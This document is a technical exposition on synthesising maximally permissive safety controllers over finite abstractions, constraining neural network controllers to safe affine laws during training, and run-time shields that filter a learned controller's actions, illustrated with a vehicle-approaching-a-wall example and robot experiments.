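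Meyer and colleagues define a safety controller as a map from cells to sets of actions with three properties: every action it allows is available, every cell where it allows an action is safe, and every allowed action leads only to cells where the map again allows an action. This definition also implies that there is a unique largest safe controller, because such maps can be combined in the same way as controlled invariant sets to give a single map that contains all the others.

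### Running time

A simple program goes through the whole model on every pass, which can be slow if each pass deletes only one cell. For example, in a one-way corridor of $n$ cells that ends at a cliff, the first pass deletes the last cell, the second deletes the one before it, and so on, so the program needs $n$ passes over a model with $n$ transitions. *Featured Games* (2020) gives a quadratic time bound for this kind of repeated calculation in reachability games.

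A better program works backwards from the cells it deletes. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a version with a queue and a counter for each position of the controller. For a finite model with cells and actions, it works as follows:

1. For each cell, count the available actions and list all pairs of a cell and an action that can lead to it.
2. Put all unsafe cells, and any cells without available actions, into a queue.
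3. Take a cell from the queue. For each pair on its list, cross out the action if it is still present, and lower the count for the cell where the action starts. If the count reaches zero, add that cell to the queue unless it has been there before.
4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty. The actions that remain in cells that never entered the queue are the allowable ones.

Each cell enters the queue at most once, so step 3 uses each transition at most once. The total time is proportional to the number of cells plus the number of transitions. In the wall example, the program builds its lists from all 201 transitions and then follows only 55 of them backwards.

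The order of deletion does not affect the result. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) describes a version that deletes one position at a time, in any order, and reaches the same winning set as the version with passes.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) also gives a running time proportional to the number of edges in the game graph. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound for computing an attractor, the set of positions from which a player can force a visit to a target. The losing cells are the environment's attractor when the target is the set of unsafe cells.

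*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states the bound as the number of states times the number of actions. This can be too low for a symbolic abstraction, because one action may have many successors. The maze model from the previous section, for example, has more than eight times as many transitions as cell-action pairs. The program has to account for the transitions because a single losing successor rules out an action.

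### Why reaching a goal has no largest controller

The algorithm for reaching a goal looks almost the same. If $T$ is the set of goal cells, Girard's version is

$$R_0 = T, \qquad R_{k+1} = T \cup \mathrm{Pre}(R_k).$$

This time the set grows, because each pass adds the cells from which the controller can force the next cell to lie in the current set. $R_k$ therefore contains the cells from which the controller can guarantee reaching the goal within $k$ steps. The algorithm ends for the same reason as before, and the final set contains exactly the cells from which some controller can guarantee reaching the goal.

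But staying in this set is not enough to reach the goal. Suppose the vehicle is standing still in cell 5 and has to get within two metres of the wall without hitting it. It can accelerate to speed 1 and hold that speed until it arrives, which takes at most four steps. It can also wait any finite number of steps before setting off. Each of these plans succeeds, so a controller that contained all successful controllers would have to allow waiting after any number of earlier waits. It would then also allow the vehicle to wait forever and never reach the goal.

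Bernet and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs whenever a game contains an endless losing path through winning positions. For any finite beginning of such a path, some winning controller follows it that far and then switches to a winning strategy. A controller that contained all of these would allow every finite beginning, and therefore the whole losing path. They also prove that any game with a largest winning controller is essentially a safety game, because one can relabel its positions as safe and unsafe so that the same controller is the largest winning controller for the new game.

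Safety games avoid this problem because any path that enters an unsafe cell does so after finitely many moves, and no safe controller allows that sequence of moves. A path is therefore safe if all its finite beginnings are safe. By contrast, a path that waits forever never reaches the goal, even though the goal is still reachable after every step.

The designer can avoid this by setting a deadline, adding a counter for the steps taken so far, and treating a missed deadline as unsafe. This turns the task into a safety game, which has a largest controller. The deadline is arbitrary, though, and a later one allows more waiting. Bernet and colleagues use counters in a similar way for a wider class of requirements. Their controller contains all the behaviour of every winning controller that depends only on the current position, but not of every winning controller with memory. The new safety game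 can be exponentially larger than the original.

Another option is to add a rule about the controller's long-run behavior. Anand and colleagues first forbid moves that leave the winning set. For safety alone, this already gives the maximally permissive controller. For tasks that require the system to visit a target repeatedly, they add conditions on groups of moves. If the system visits the starting points of a group infinitely often, the controller must also take moves from that group infinitely often. Such a rule would let the vehicle wait any number of times, as long as it does not wait forever. No single wait breaks the rule, so a component that checks one action at a time cannot enforce it.

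*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) attaches a penalty to the moves that a controller forbids and looks for a controller with the lowest penalty. Designers can then compare controllers even when none of them contains all the others, but the result depends on the penalties they choose.

### From cells back to the plant

To use the result on the plant, the controller finds a winning cell that contains the current state and looks up its allowable actions. With $Q(x)$ again denoting the set of cells that contain $x$, the actions allowed at $x$ are

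$$\tilde A(x) = \bigcup_{q \in Q(x) \cap R^*} \hat A(q).$$

If the cells do not overlap, this is the table entry for a single cell. A vehicle 3.2 metres from the wall and moving at speed 2 is in cell 3, so it has to brake. If a state is on an edge shared by closed cells, the controller may use the actions of any winning cell that contains the state. After the first step, all the cells that contain the state are winning, because the model lists every cell that the plant's next state can belong to.

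The feedback refinement relation of Reissig and colleagues guarantees that this controller keeps the plant safe. Let $W^*$ be the set of all states in winning cells. From each state $x$ in $W^*$, every action in $\tilde A(x)$ keeps the plant in $W^*$, whatever the disturbance. So $W^*$ is controlled invariant and lies inside $C^*$, the largest controlled invariant set. Therefore $\tilde A(x) \subseteq A(x)$, meaning that every action the finite model allows is also in the plant's exact allowable-action set.

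$W^*$ is usually a union of many boxes, and Girard notes that this shape is unsuitable as a constraint in real-time optimisation. For the robot that got stuck in a corner, he instead requires each plan to end in a single box inside $W^*$. To choose the box for the next plan, the program takes the state where the current plan ends, looks up an allowable action there, and uses the region covered by that action's successor cells in the finite model. The next plan can then follow the rest of the current one and add this action at the end, so if the first plan is feasible, a feasible plan exists at every later step. This method assumes that the plant has no disturbances.

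The inclusion $\tilde A(x) \subseteq A(x)$ does not hold in reverse. Corsi and colleagues point out that the controller is maximally permissive for the finite model, but not for the plant. The algorithm may even find no controller for a plant that has one.

The wall example is simple enough to calculate both answers. To test a new speed on the plant, we assume that the vehicle brakes at every later step and slips by the full half metre whenever it moves. At a new speed of 2, it travels 2 metres and then 1 metre before it stops, and slips by half a metre each time, so it needs 4 metres in total. The same calculation for the other speeds gives:

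| New speed | Allowable in the model from | Allowable on the plant from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 metres | 0 metres |
| 1 | 2 metres | 1.5 metres |
| 2 | 5 metres | 4 metres |
| 3 | 9 metres | 7.5 metres |

Part of the difference arises because all states in a cell share one set of actions. Cell 1 at speed 2 contains distances from 1 up to 2 metres. The vehicle can stop in time only from 1.5 metres or more, so the whole cell is losing.

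The error then spreads to cells that contain no dangerous states. At speed 3, the vehicle can stop safely from every distance in cell 4. If it brakes, it is still at least 1.5 metres from the wall after one step, and it can stop from there. But this position lies in cell 1 at speed 2, which is losing because it includes distances below 1.5 metres. The algorithm therefore also deletes cell 4 at speed 3. In the model, the environment has a winning strategy from cell 4, but the vehicle can never get from there to the dangerous part of cell 1.

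Half-metre cells would remove the difference in this example, because the exact limits would then fall on cell boundaries. In general, some error remains however small the cells are. The result also depends on the choice of action labels. If the model contains only some of the plant's actions, "maximally permissive" means that the controller allows as many of those as possible, and a cell may be losing only because the model omits an action that would have kept the plant safe.

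## Restricting a network's weights to safe controllers during training

A finite model assigns a set of allowable actions to each cell, but a neural network computes its action from the exact state. To train a network that stays within those sets, a designer first has to know which formulas for computing the action are safe. In the finite model that Sun and Shoukry built in 2021, the labels are sets of affine feedback laws, so a designer can see which laws are safe in each cell. During training, a linear program adjusts the network's last layer so that the network computes only laws from one of the safe sets.

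### From a set of gains to a set of actions

A ReLU network computes $u = Kx + b$ on each of its linear regions. Sun and Shoukry bound the entries of $K$ and $b$ and divide the resulting range into pieces they call controller partitions. For a robot with three state variables and one action, $K$ has three gains and $b$ is a single offset, so each partition is a four-dimensional box. The bounds apply to the gains and offsets, not to the network's weights, so the model covers networks of any depth and width whose affine pieces lie within the bounds.

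At a given state, a controller partition becomes a set of actions. Suppose there is one action, and the partition contains all gains within $r_K$ of a central gain $K_c$, entry by entry, and all offsets within $r_b$ of $b_c$. The possible actions at $x$ then form the interval

$$K_c x + b_c \pm (r_K |x| + r_b),$$

where $|x|$ is the vector of absolute values. The interval moves as the state changes, and it is wider where the coordinates are larger. A partition that is narrow enough near the origin may therefore allow too wide a range of actions far from it.

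In the wall example, suppose again that the vehicle can change its speed by any amount between $-1$ and 1, and it is in cell 3 at exactly speed 2. Consider the laws $u = kd + b$ with $k$ between 0.2 and 0.3 and $b$ between $-1.6$ and $-1.5$. At 3.2 metres from the wall, they give actions from $-0.96$ to $-0.54$. Over the whole cell, the actions range from $-1$ to $-0.3$, and the vehicle's next position is between 1.1 and 2.8 metres from the wall, in cell 1 or 2.

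An action box from $-1$ to $-0.3$ would also lead to cell 0. It lets the vehicle brake by only 0.3 when it is 3 metres from the wall. No law in the partition allows this, because they all make the vehicle brake harder at shorter distances. To benefit from this dependence on distance, the program that bounds the reachable set has to keep the link between state and action. If it computes the range of actions first and then treats that range as independent of the state, it gets the same result as for the box.

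### The posterior graph and the safe partitions

For a cell $q$ and a partition $P$, the states that the plant can reach in one step are

$$\mathrm{Post}(q,P) = \{\, f(x, Kx+b) : x \in X_q,\ (K,b) \in P \,\}.$$

An over-approximation of this set determines the transitions, as it does for single actions. Sun and Shoukry call the finished model the posterior graph. Their theory leaves out disturbances, but a bounded disturbance only enlarges the reachable sets. Each obstacle is a single cell with no outgoing transitions, and so is the goal, so the graph models the plant only until it reaches one of these cells.

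The algorithm for deleting unsafe cells is the one from the previous section, with partitions in place of actions. If $\hat F(q,P)$ contains the successors of $q$ under $P$ and $R^*$ contains the cells that survive, the safe partitions are

$$P_{\text{safe}}(q) = \{\, P : \hat F(q,P) \subseteq R^* \,\}.$$

Sun and Shoukry illustrate this with three free cells, an obstacle, a goal and two partitions. In the first cell, only the first partition is safe, because the second may lead to the obstacle. In the second cell, both partitions are safe. In the third cell, both partitions may lead to the obstacle, so the algorithm deletes the cell.

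Suppose a controller is piecewise affine within each surviving cell $q$ and takes all its gains and offsets there from a partition in $P_{\text{safe}}(q)$. By the main theorem, if the plant starts in a surviving cell, it never enters an obstacle under this controller. At each state, the controller applies one affine law from a safe partition, so the next state lies in a surviving cell, and the soundness argument for single actions still applies.

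The proof uses only the affine law active at the current state, so the controller doesn't need to be continuous. Different affine laws in the same cell could even come from different safe partitions. Sun and Shoukry nevertheless choose one partition per cell, which makes training easier because a single partition is convex and a union of several usually is not.

The proof also assumes that every reachable state belongs to some cell. If a reachable set extends beyond the partitioned state space, the part outside intersects no cell and adds no transition. A designer can fix this by treating everything outside as an obstacle, like the collision cell in the wall example.

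### Projecting the output layer

Sun and Shoukry train a separate local network for each surviving cell and assign it one safe partition, $P^*$. They then use a linear program, which they call the projection, to change the output layer's weights so that the network's affine pieces lie in $P^*$.

Let $h(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer, and let $V$ and $c$ be the weights and biases of the output layer, which has no ReLU of its own. The network computes $N(x) = Vh(x) + c$. On linear region $i$, the hidden layers compute an affine function $h(x) = H_i x + g_i$, so the network's gain and offset there are

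$$K_i = V H_i, \qquad b_i = V g_i + c.$$

The regions' boundaries are where hidden units switch on or off, so changing the output layer's parameters $V$ and $c$ does not move them. The gains $K_i$ and offsets $b_i$ depend linearly on these parameters. Since $P^*$ has flat faces, requiring $(K_i, b_i)$ to lie in $P^*$ for every region that meets the cell gives a finite list of linear inequalities in $V$ and $c$.

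Among all the output layers that satisfy these inequalities, Sun and Shoukry look for one that changes the trained network as little as possible. If $\Delta V$ and $\Delta c$ are the changes in the weights and biases, the total change in the network's outputs at $x$ is at most

$$\sum_{i,j} |\Delta V_{ij}|\, h_j(x) + \sum_i |\Delta c_i|.$$

The bound holds because every $h_j(x)$ is the output of a ReLU and cannot be negative. The regions divide the cell into pieces, and the bound is an affine function of $x$ on each piece, so its maximum over the cell occurs at a corner of one of the pieces. The program minimises the largest value of the bound over these finitely many corners. Adding one variable for each absolute value and one for the maximum makes the problem a linear program. In the robot experiments, the local networks have three inputs, four hidden units and one output, so the linear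 program has only 11 variables, and the hidden units divide the state space into at most 15 regions.

For example, on the one-dimensional cell from 0.5 to 1.5, the network $\max\{x,0\} - \max\{x-1,0\}$ equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the safe partition contains gains from 0 to 0.8 and offsets from 0 to 1, the projection's linear program multiplies both output weights by 0.8, so the new network equals $0.8x$ up to 1 and then stays at 0.8.

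The bound on the change is 0.4, but the output changes by at most 0.2. The bound is too high because it adds the absolute values of the two weight changes, which have opposite signs and partly cancel. Adding an offset of 0.15 would reduce the largest change to 0.05 and still satisfy the constraints, but the program does not select this solution because its bound is higher. A slightly larger linear program could minimise the largest true change, which also occurs at a corner. This would improve performance without affecting safety, which depends only on the constraints.

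The linear program can also have no solution. Where all the units in the last hidden layer are off, the gain is zero whatever the output weights. If this happens anywhere in the cell and $P^*$ contains only non-zero gains, no output layer can satisfy the constraints. In a network with one hidden layer, a designer can avoid this by reserving one unit for each state variable and keeping those units on throughout the cell. The output layer can then produce any affine law by giving all the other units zero weight.

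A large correction could undo much of what the network has learned, so Sun and Shoukry also bias the training. In imitation learning, where the network copies an expert's recorded actions, they use only examples that some law in $P^*$ could have produced. In reinforcement learning, they give a high reward for such actions. The algorithm can alternate between training and projection, but in their experiments a single projection at the end was enough and usually changed the weights very little.

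### Steering the training towards a goal

The same partition may contain laws that reach the goal and laws that never do. The posterior graph cannot separate them, because a transition from $q$ to $q'$ does not mean that every state in $q$ can reach $q'$. To choose between the safe partitions, Sun and Shoukry build a second graph from the sets

$$\mathrm{Pre}(q',P) = \{\, x : f(x,Kx+b) \in X_{q'} \text{ for some } (K,b) \in P \,\}.$$

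This predecessor graph has a transition from $q$ to $q'$ under a safe partition $P$ if at least one state in $q$ belongs to $\mathrm{Pre}(q',P)$. A cell's distance from the goal is the length of its shortest path there. For each cell and each safe partition, the program computes the part of the cell from which some law in the partition leads to a cell closer to the goal. It then picks the partition for which this part has the largest volume.

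Projection doesn't guarantee that the network will reach the goal, because it only ensures that the network's laws lie in the chosen partition. At a given state, only one law in the partition may make progress, and the network may compute a different one. At some states in the cell, there may be no law in the partition that makes progress. The volumes therefore only rank the candidates, and if training with the first one fails, the designer may have to try the next.

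Sun and Shoukry show that the combined controller is guaranteed to reach the goal if each local network moves every state in its cell to a cell closer to the goal, along paths short enough to meet the deadline. This condition has to be verified after training. If one cell fails the test, only its network needs more training.

A designer could instead run the reachability algorithm from the previous section on the posterior graph. Every law in a partition chosen this way would make progress toward the goal. But a single spurious successor further from the goal can rule out a partition, so the algorithm may find no solution for cells from which a trained network would succeed.

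### Joining the local networks

The combined controller multiplies each local network's output by an indicator, which is 1 if the state is inside that network's cell and 0 otherwise, and adds the results. Sun and Shoukry compute the indicator as a product of step functions, one for each face of the cell. Only one local network is active at a time, so the action can jump when the plant crosses into another cell. The safety proof allows such jumps, but they can make the motion jerky.

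The construction has a flaw at the borders between cells. Neighboring cells share a face, and both cells' step functions return 1 there. The controller therefore adds the outputs of two networks for a state on the face, and the sum of two safe actions may be unsafe. Half-open cells like those in the wall example avoid the problem.

### The 2021 experiments

Sun and Shoukry first simulated a wheeled robot whose network controls only its turning rate. They divided the heading into 8 intervals and the gains and offsets into 160 boxes. They divided one workspace into a uniform grid of 552 cells and the other into a non-uniform grid of 904. The expert for imitation learning was a model predictive controller.

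For the first workspace, computing the reachable sets took 53 seconds, building the posterior graph took 82 seconds, and finding the safe partitions took less than a tenth of a second. Collecting the expert's data took 367 seconds, and training and projecting the local networks took 463 seconds. The total was about 16 minutes on one processor core, compared with about 26 minutes for the second workspace. Sun and Shoukry chose starting states close to the obstacles or heading towards them, and all the trajectories they show avoid the obstacles and reach the goal.

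Sun and Shoukry then used the same data to train single networks by plain imitation learning, with two hidden layers of 10 units, two of 64 or three of 128. For each network, they found starting states from which the robot's path was unsafe, while their own controllers stayed safe from the same states. The experiment shows that failures exist but does not measure how common they are. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the largest single network has about 33,700 parameters, while the 400 cells that Sun and Shoukry count as safe and reachable in the first workspace need only about 8,400 in total.

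Sun and Shoukry tested their method on a small robotic car called PiCar. They trained the local networks by reinforcement learning and added a bounded disturbance to the reachable sets to cover errors in the model. A motion-capture system measured the car's state, and a Raspberry Pi ran the controller. The car drove several laps of a track without a collision, but the guarantee holds for the real car only if the model's errors stay within the assumed bound.

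Sun and Shoukry also measured computing time, which they describe as growing linearly with the number of cells and the number of partitions. Their figures support this for partitions and for computing the reachable sets, but not for building the graph. When they doubled the number of cells from 552 to 1,104, the time to build the graph roughly quadrupled, from 82 to 333 seconds. It also quadrupled when they went from 904 to 1,808 cells in the second workspace. This is probably because the program compares every reachable set with every cell. On a regular grid, it could instead calculate directly which cells a box intersects.

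To test higher dimensions, they used a simple linear plant that they describe as a chain of integrators, with two actions and a fixed number of partitions:

| State variables | Cells | Reachable sets (s) | Posterior graph (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 | 34.2 |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 | 521.0 |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258.1 | 9,840.4 |

Building the graph for ten dimensions took more than two and a half hours, even with a very coarse grid. The number of cells quadruples with every two added dimensions, equivalent to splitting each new state variable into only two intervals. With ten intervals for each of the eight added variables, the grid would have 6.9 billion cells.

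As in the maze problem, the specification in these experiments applies only at the sampling instants, so the obstacles would need a margin to rule out collisions between updates. The robot's equations also keep its heading constant during each step, although a real robot turns continuously.

### Tasks that are unknown during training

If the obstacles move, the safe partitions change and some of the local networks may no longer be safe. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) extends the framework to tasks that become known only after training. It expresses each task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events, such as "visit A, then B or C, and always avoid D". The obstacles and the exact dynamics may also be unknown during training.

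They plan a library with one network for every pair of a cell and a controller partition, instead of one network per cell. Each network goes through the same projection, so its behavior in its cell stays within its partition. Once the task is known, an algorithm selects the network to use in each cell. Their toy example has 6 cells and 2 partitions, so its library has 12 networks. A full library for the grid from the first 2021 workspace would contain 88,320 networks, so they train only those that a set of training tasks requires. If a new task requires a missing network, they fine-tune the trained network whose cell and partition are closest.

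For each cell and partition, the selection algorithm computes the probability of moving to every other cell. It combines these probabilities with a finite automaton that tracks which parts of the task are complete. Dynamic programming then finds the partition that gives the highest probability of completing the task within $H$ steps. The choice depends on the automaton's state as well as the cell because the robot may have to act differently in the same place before and after visiting A, which a single network that receives only the robot's state cannot do.

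The finite model computes its transition probabilities from one point, the centre of the cell, and one law, the centre of the partition. It is therefore an approximation and not an over-approximation like the posterior graph. Sun and Shoukry make up for this by bounding the error. If $\hat p$ is the success probability computed from the model and $p$ is the true one, then

$$|p - \hat p| \le H Z \Delta,$$

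where $Z$ is the number of automaton states. The term $\Delta$ shrinks with the cells and the partitions, and it grows with the sensitivity of the plant and the networks. For a task with 50 steps and three automaton states, $\Delta$ has to be below $1/150$ before the bound is less than 1. So the theorem guarantees that a fine enough grid works, but on a coarse one it may provide no information.

In the dissertation *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems*, Xiaowu Sun (2022) trained local networks with this method in one workspace and used them in five others, where all the trajectories shown avoid the obstacles and reach the goal. A second experiment compares the method with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm designed to learn from training tasks how to adapt quickly to new ones. PEARL steered the PiCar safely in the workspace where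 it was trained but not in three new ones, whereas the planner built from local networks succeeded in all four.

### Training first and checking afterwards

A designer can also train a network without constraining its weights and use a finite model to find where it is safe. This leaves the choice of architecture open, but training may never produce a satisfactory network. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020) takes this approach with COSYNNC, a program that alternates between reinforcement learning and checking.

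In COSYNNC, a quantizer replaces each measured state with the nearest grid point before the network receives it. The network therefore outputs the same action throughout a cell, and the finite model needs transitions for only that action. A fixed-point algorithm then finds the cells from which the network meets its specification. The next round of training can start from cells where the network still fails, or from cells next to those where it succeeds. Every update changes the network's output in many cells at once, so a cell that was safe in one round may be unsafe in the next, and only the final check applies to the finished network.

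Van der Velden wanted controllers that fit on small embedded computers, because tables of allowable actions can take up a lot of memory. He compared the networks with controllers from SCOTS, a conventional synthesis tool. The first and third plants below have to reach a target, and the second has to stay in a given set:

| Plant | Cells | Winning cells, COSYNNC / SCOTS | Time, COSYNNC / SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
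| Rocket | 20,301 | 76.8% / 76.8% | 2,842 s / 179 s |
| Two-input linear plant | 10,201 | 25.5% / 25.5% | 2,328 s / 99 s |
| DC-to-DC converter | 40,401 | 92.8% / 93.6% | 1,394 s / 380 s |

The networks had almost as many winning cells as the conventional controllers, but took about 4 to 24 times as long to produce. For the second plant, the winning cells cover the entire set in which the plant has to stay, so no controller could have more winning cells.

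How much memory the network saves depends on what it is compared with. The rocket's network takes 781 bytes, while the SCOTS controller takes 13,791 bytes even when compressed as a binary decision diagram. But the SCOTS controller stores every allowable action for each cell, and the network stores only one. The network also produces an action in losing cells, so the user needs a separate record of where the guarantee applies. The rocket's network and this record together take 2,594 bytes, compared with 3,014 for a decision diagram that stores the same actions. For the two-input plant, the decision diagram is smaller, at 1,197 bytes compared with 1,414 for the network and its record.

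The check for linear plants, which include all three in the table, can also miss transitions. The program computes the exact set of states reachable from a cell, but it lists another cell as a successor only if this set contains one of that cell's corners or has its centre in that cell. A reachable set can overlap a cell without meeting either condition. With a correct intersection test, some of the reported winning cells might turn out to be losing.

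In NNSynth, a method from Sun's dissertation, the network restricts the finite model rather than the reverse. A network trained on expert data gives an action for each cell, and the finite model contains only these actions and others close to them. An algorithm then searches this smaller model for a controller with a probabilistic guarantee. If it finds none, another round of training starts from the best controller so far. The network does not have to be safe, because the guarantee applies to the controller that the algorithm finds.

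More recent methods also leave the weights unconstrained during training. Corsi and colleagues (2025) replace unsafe actions at run time, and Kresse and colleagues (2026) repair the network after training.

### Accepting violations of bounded size

A designer who cannot find a network that is safe everywhere can sometimes still limit how badly the network fails. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) train a single network for a polygonal robot among obstacles. They first fit it to recorded safe trajectories. Then they divide the state space into cells, over-approximate the states the robot can reach from each cell under the current network, and measure how much these sets overlap the unsafe states. They add this overlap to the loss function as a penalty, so further training pushes the reachable sets away from the obstacles.

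Each update changes the network and therefore the reachable sets, so the program also adjusts the cells during training. It splits cells whose reachable sets overlap the unsafe states and can merge others. Cells far from the obstacles can stay large because even a rough bound shows that they are safe. Any overlap that remains after training gives a worst-case bound on the violation and shows where it can occur.

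Vlantis and colleagues criticise an earlier method that matches Sun and Shoukry's 2021 framework. They object that it treats the robot as a point and that switching between local networks can make the motion uneven. A single continuous network avoids the switching. They also argue that the method needs enough data to train weights that fall within the safe regions. This objection is weaker because the projection enforces safety whatever the data, as long as the linear program has a solution. Data matter more for whether the robot reaches its goal.

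The penalty can reduce violations but cannot rule them out, and a robot that violates a wall constraint by a bounded amount still hits the wall. The bound is most useful when the designer has added a safety margin around the obstacles. If the remaining overlap is smaller than the margin, the robot may enter the margin but does not touch the obstacle.

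## Filtering a trained network's actions while it runs

A network with unconstrained weights can still control a plant safely if another program, called a shield, checks each action before it reaches the actuators. The shield uses the table of allowable actions computed on the finite model, so a designer can build it without knowing anything about the network.

### One control step with a shield

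At every control step, the shield goes through the same short procedure:

1. Find the cell that contains the measured state. On a uniform grid, this takes one subtraction, one division and one rounding per state variable.
2. Look up the allowable actions for that cell.
3. If the network's action is among them, send it to the plant unchanged.
4. Otherwise, send one of the allowable actions instead.

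With $\tilde A(x)$ as the set of actions that the finite model allows at state $x$, the shield is the function

$$S(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \in \tilde A(x),\\ \text{some } u' \in \tilde A(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the wall example, the table lists only "brake" for cell 3 at speed 2, so the vehicle brakes there even if the network proposes "hold". In the following run, the network has learned nothing about walls and proposes "accelerate" at every step. The vehicle slips by 0.2 metres whenever it moves.

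| Step | Distance | Speed | Allowable actions | Action applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0 | hold, accelerate | accelerate |
| 2 | 10.3 | 1 | all | accelerate |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2 | brake, hold | hold |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2 | brake, hold | hold |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2 | brake | brake |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1 | brake, hold | hold |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1 | brake | brake |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0 | hold | hold |

From the third step on, the shield replaces every proposal. The vehicle stops 1.3 metres from the wall and stays there.

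### Why any network will do

An allowable action taken in a winning cell always leads to another winning cell, by the soundness argument for the finite model. The shield sends the plant only allowable actions, so a plant that starts in a winning cell stays safe whatever the network outputs.

The network can therefore be any size, take camera images as input, or base its actions on the whole past. Verifying the network itself requires its weights and, according to Corsi and colleagues, often fails on large networks.

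The guarantee depends on the starting state. The table lists no actions for a losing cell, so the shield needs another rule there. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool whose models include probabilities. If every action is too risky, the tool allows those with the lowest probability of an accident.

Corsi and colleagues call a shield minimally intervening if every replacement is necessary, meaning that the network's own action could have let a disturbance push the state out of the set the shield covers. They prove that a shield has this property if it uses the maximally permissive controller, because it then replaces only actions that no safe controller could allow. A smaller table could also keep the vehicle safe, for instance by making it brake in every state, but it would overrule the network far more often.

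The finite model determines when the shield must intervene, and it is more cautious than the plant requires. At 4.5 metres and speed 2, for example, the shield makes the vehicle brake even though holding its speed would still be safe.

The number of interventions in a run also depends on which actions the shield substitutes, because different actions lead to different states.

### Choosing the replacement

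Corsi and colleagues replace an unsafe action with the nearest allowable one,

$$u' = \underset{\hat u \in \tilde A(x)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \hat u - u \rVert .$$

If the table lists single actions, the program picks the one closest to $u$. If it lists boxes, then for each box the program moves each component of $u$ to the nearest value inside the box. It then keeps the result closest to $u$.

The action this projection picks depends on the units. The robot in Corsi and colleagues' experiments has forward speeds from $-0.4$ to 0.4 and turning rates from $-4$ to 4. Without rescaling, full speed ahead and full speed in reverse are 0.8 apart, which is less than the distance between two turning rates that differ by 1. A designer can rescale the components, but the nearest action may still be a poor one in the long run. Corsi and colleagues describe the best choice of replacement as an open problem.

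Masking works inside the network's decision. Many networks give each action a score, which the program converts into a probability $\pi(u \mid x)$. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescale the rest:

$$\pi_m(u \mid x) = \frac{\pi(u \mid x)}{\sum_{\hat u \in \tilde A(x)} \pi(\hat u \mid x)} \qquad \text{for } u \in \tilde A(x).$$

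Suppose that in step 3 of the run above, a network assigns 10 percent to "brake", 30 percent to "hold" and 60 percent to "accelerate". Masking removes "accelerate" and rescales the rest to 25 percent for "brake" and 75 percent for "hold". This preserves the network's relative preference between the remaining actions, but it requires access to the network's scores, so the shield can no longer treat the network as a black box.

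For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the whole action range linearly onto an allowable box with the same centre. This also changes actions that were already safe, so the method is not minimally intervening. For example, if the range is from $-1$ to 1 and the allowable box is from $-0.5$ to 0.5, a proposed action of 0.4 becomes 0.2.

A designer can also choose among the allowable actions by a secondary cost, such as energy use, distance from a target or the size of the change from the previous action. Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, do this at every step, without a learned controller, but a shield could apply the same rule only when it intervenes. If $c(i)$ is the cost at step $i$, they minimise the worst case of

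$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \lambda^i c(i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate cost counts. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the sum approaches the long-run average, which the method uses for $\lambda = 1$. Every choice of $\lambda$ is safe because the controller takes only actions that the table allows, but performance varies. For a pole balanced on a cart, the average squared deviation from the target position in simulation was 1.610 with $\lambda = 0$, 0.023 with $\lambda = 15/16$ and 1.246 with $\lambda = 1$. The poor result for $\lambda = 1$ probably comes from the finite model's spurious behaviour, which consists of sequences of transitions that the plant can't produce. The controller guards against these sequences more as the horizon gets longer.

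Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared several replacement rules on a car that has to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. They added the shield after training and measured the average cost and number of interventions:

| Replacement rule | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random allowable action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
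| Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Learned controller's next preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The shield is the same in every row, yet the number of interventions varies by about half. The cost hardly changes, and the rule with the lowest cost intervenes most often. So a low intervention count is a poor measure of how well a shielded controller performs.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

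A shield that intervenes only at the last safe moment can make the motion abrupt. If sudden changes are merely undesirable, a secondary cost can reduce them. In Meyer, Rungger and colleagues' cart experiment, a controller that minimised only the immediate cost of changing the action changed it in about 77 percent of steps, compared with 37 percent for one with $\lambda = 1/2$.

A safety specification should cover sudden changes in motion if they could injure a passenger or damage the machine. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, construct shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They compute speed by dividing the difference between successive positions by the time step, then compute acceleration from successive speeds and jerk from successive accelerations in the same way.

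To enforce a limit on jerk, the shield has to store the last three positions and combine them with each possible next position, because jerk depends on four successive positions. In general, a limit on the $k$th derivative requires $k$ stored positions, and Cano and colleagues prove that some specifications cannot be enforced with fewer. If each stored history is treated as one state of the finite model, the usual deletion algorithm finds the allowable actions.

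In the wall example, such a limit might prevent the vehicle from braking directly after accelerating, so that it has to hold its speed for at least one step in between. Its state then includes the previous action. If it has just accelerated to speed 2, it must travel up to 2.5 metres at that speed and another 1.5 metres at speed 1 before it stops. Without the limit, it could brake at once and would need only 1.5 metres. The shield therefore has to intervene earlier, when a gentler correction is still enough.

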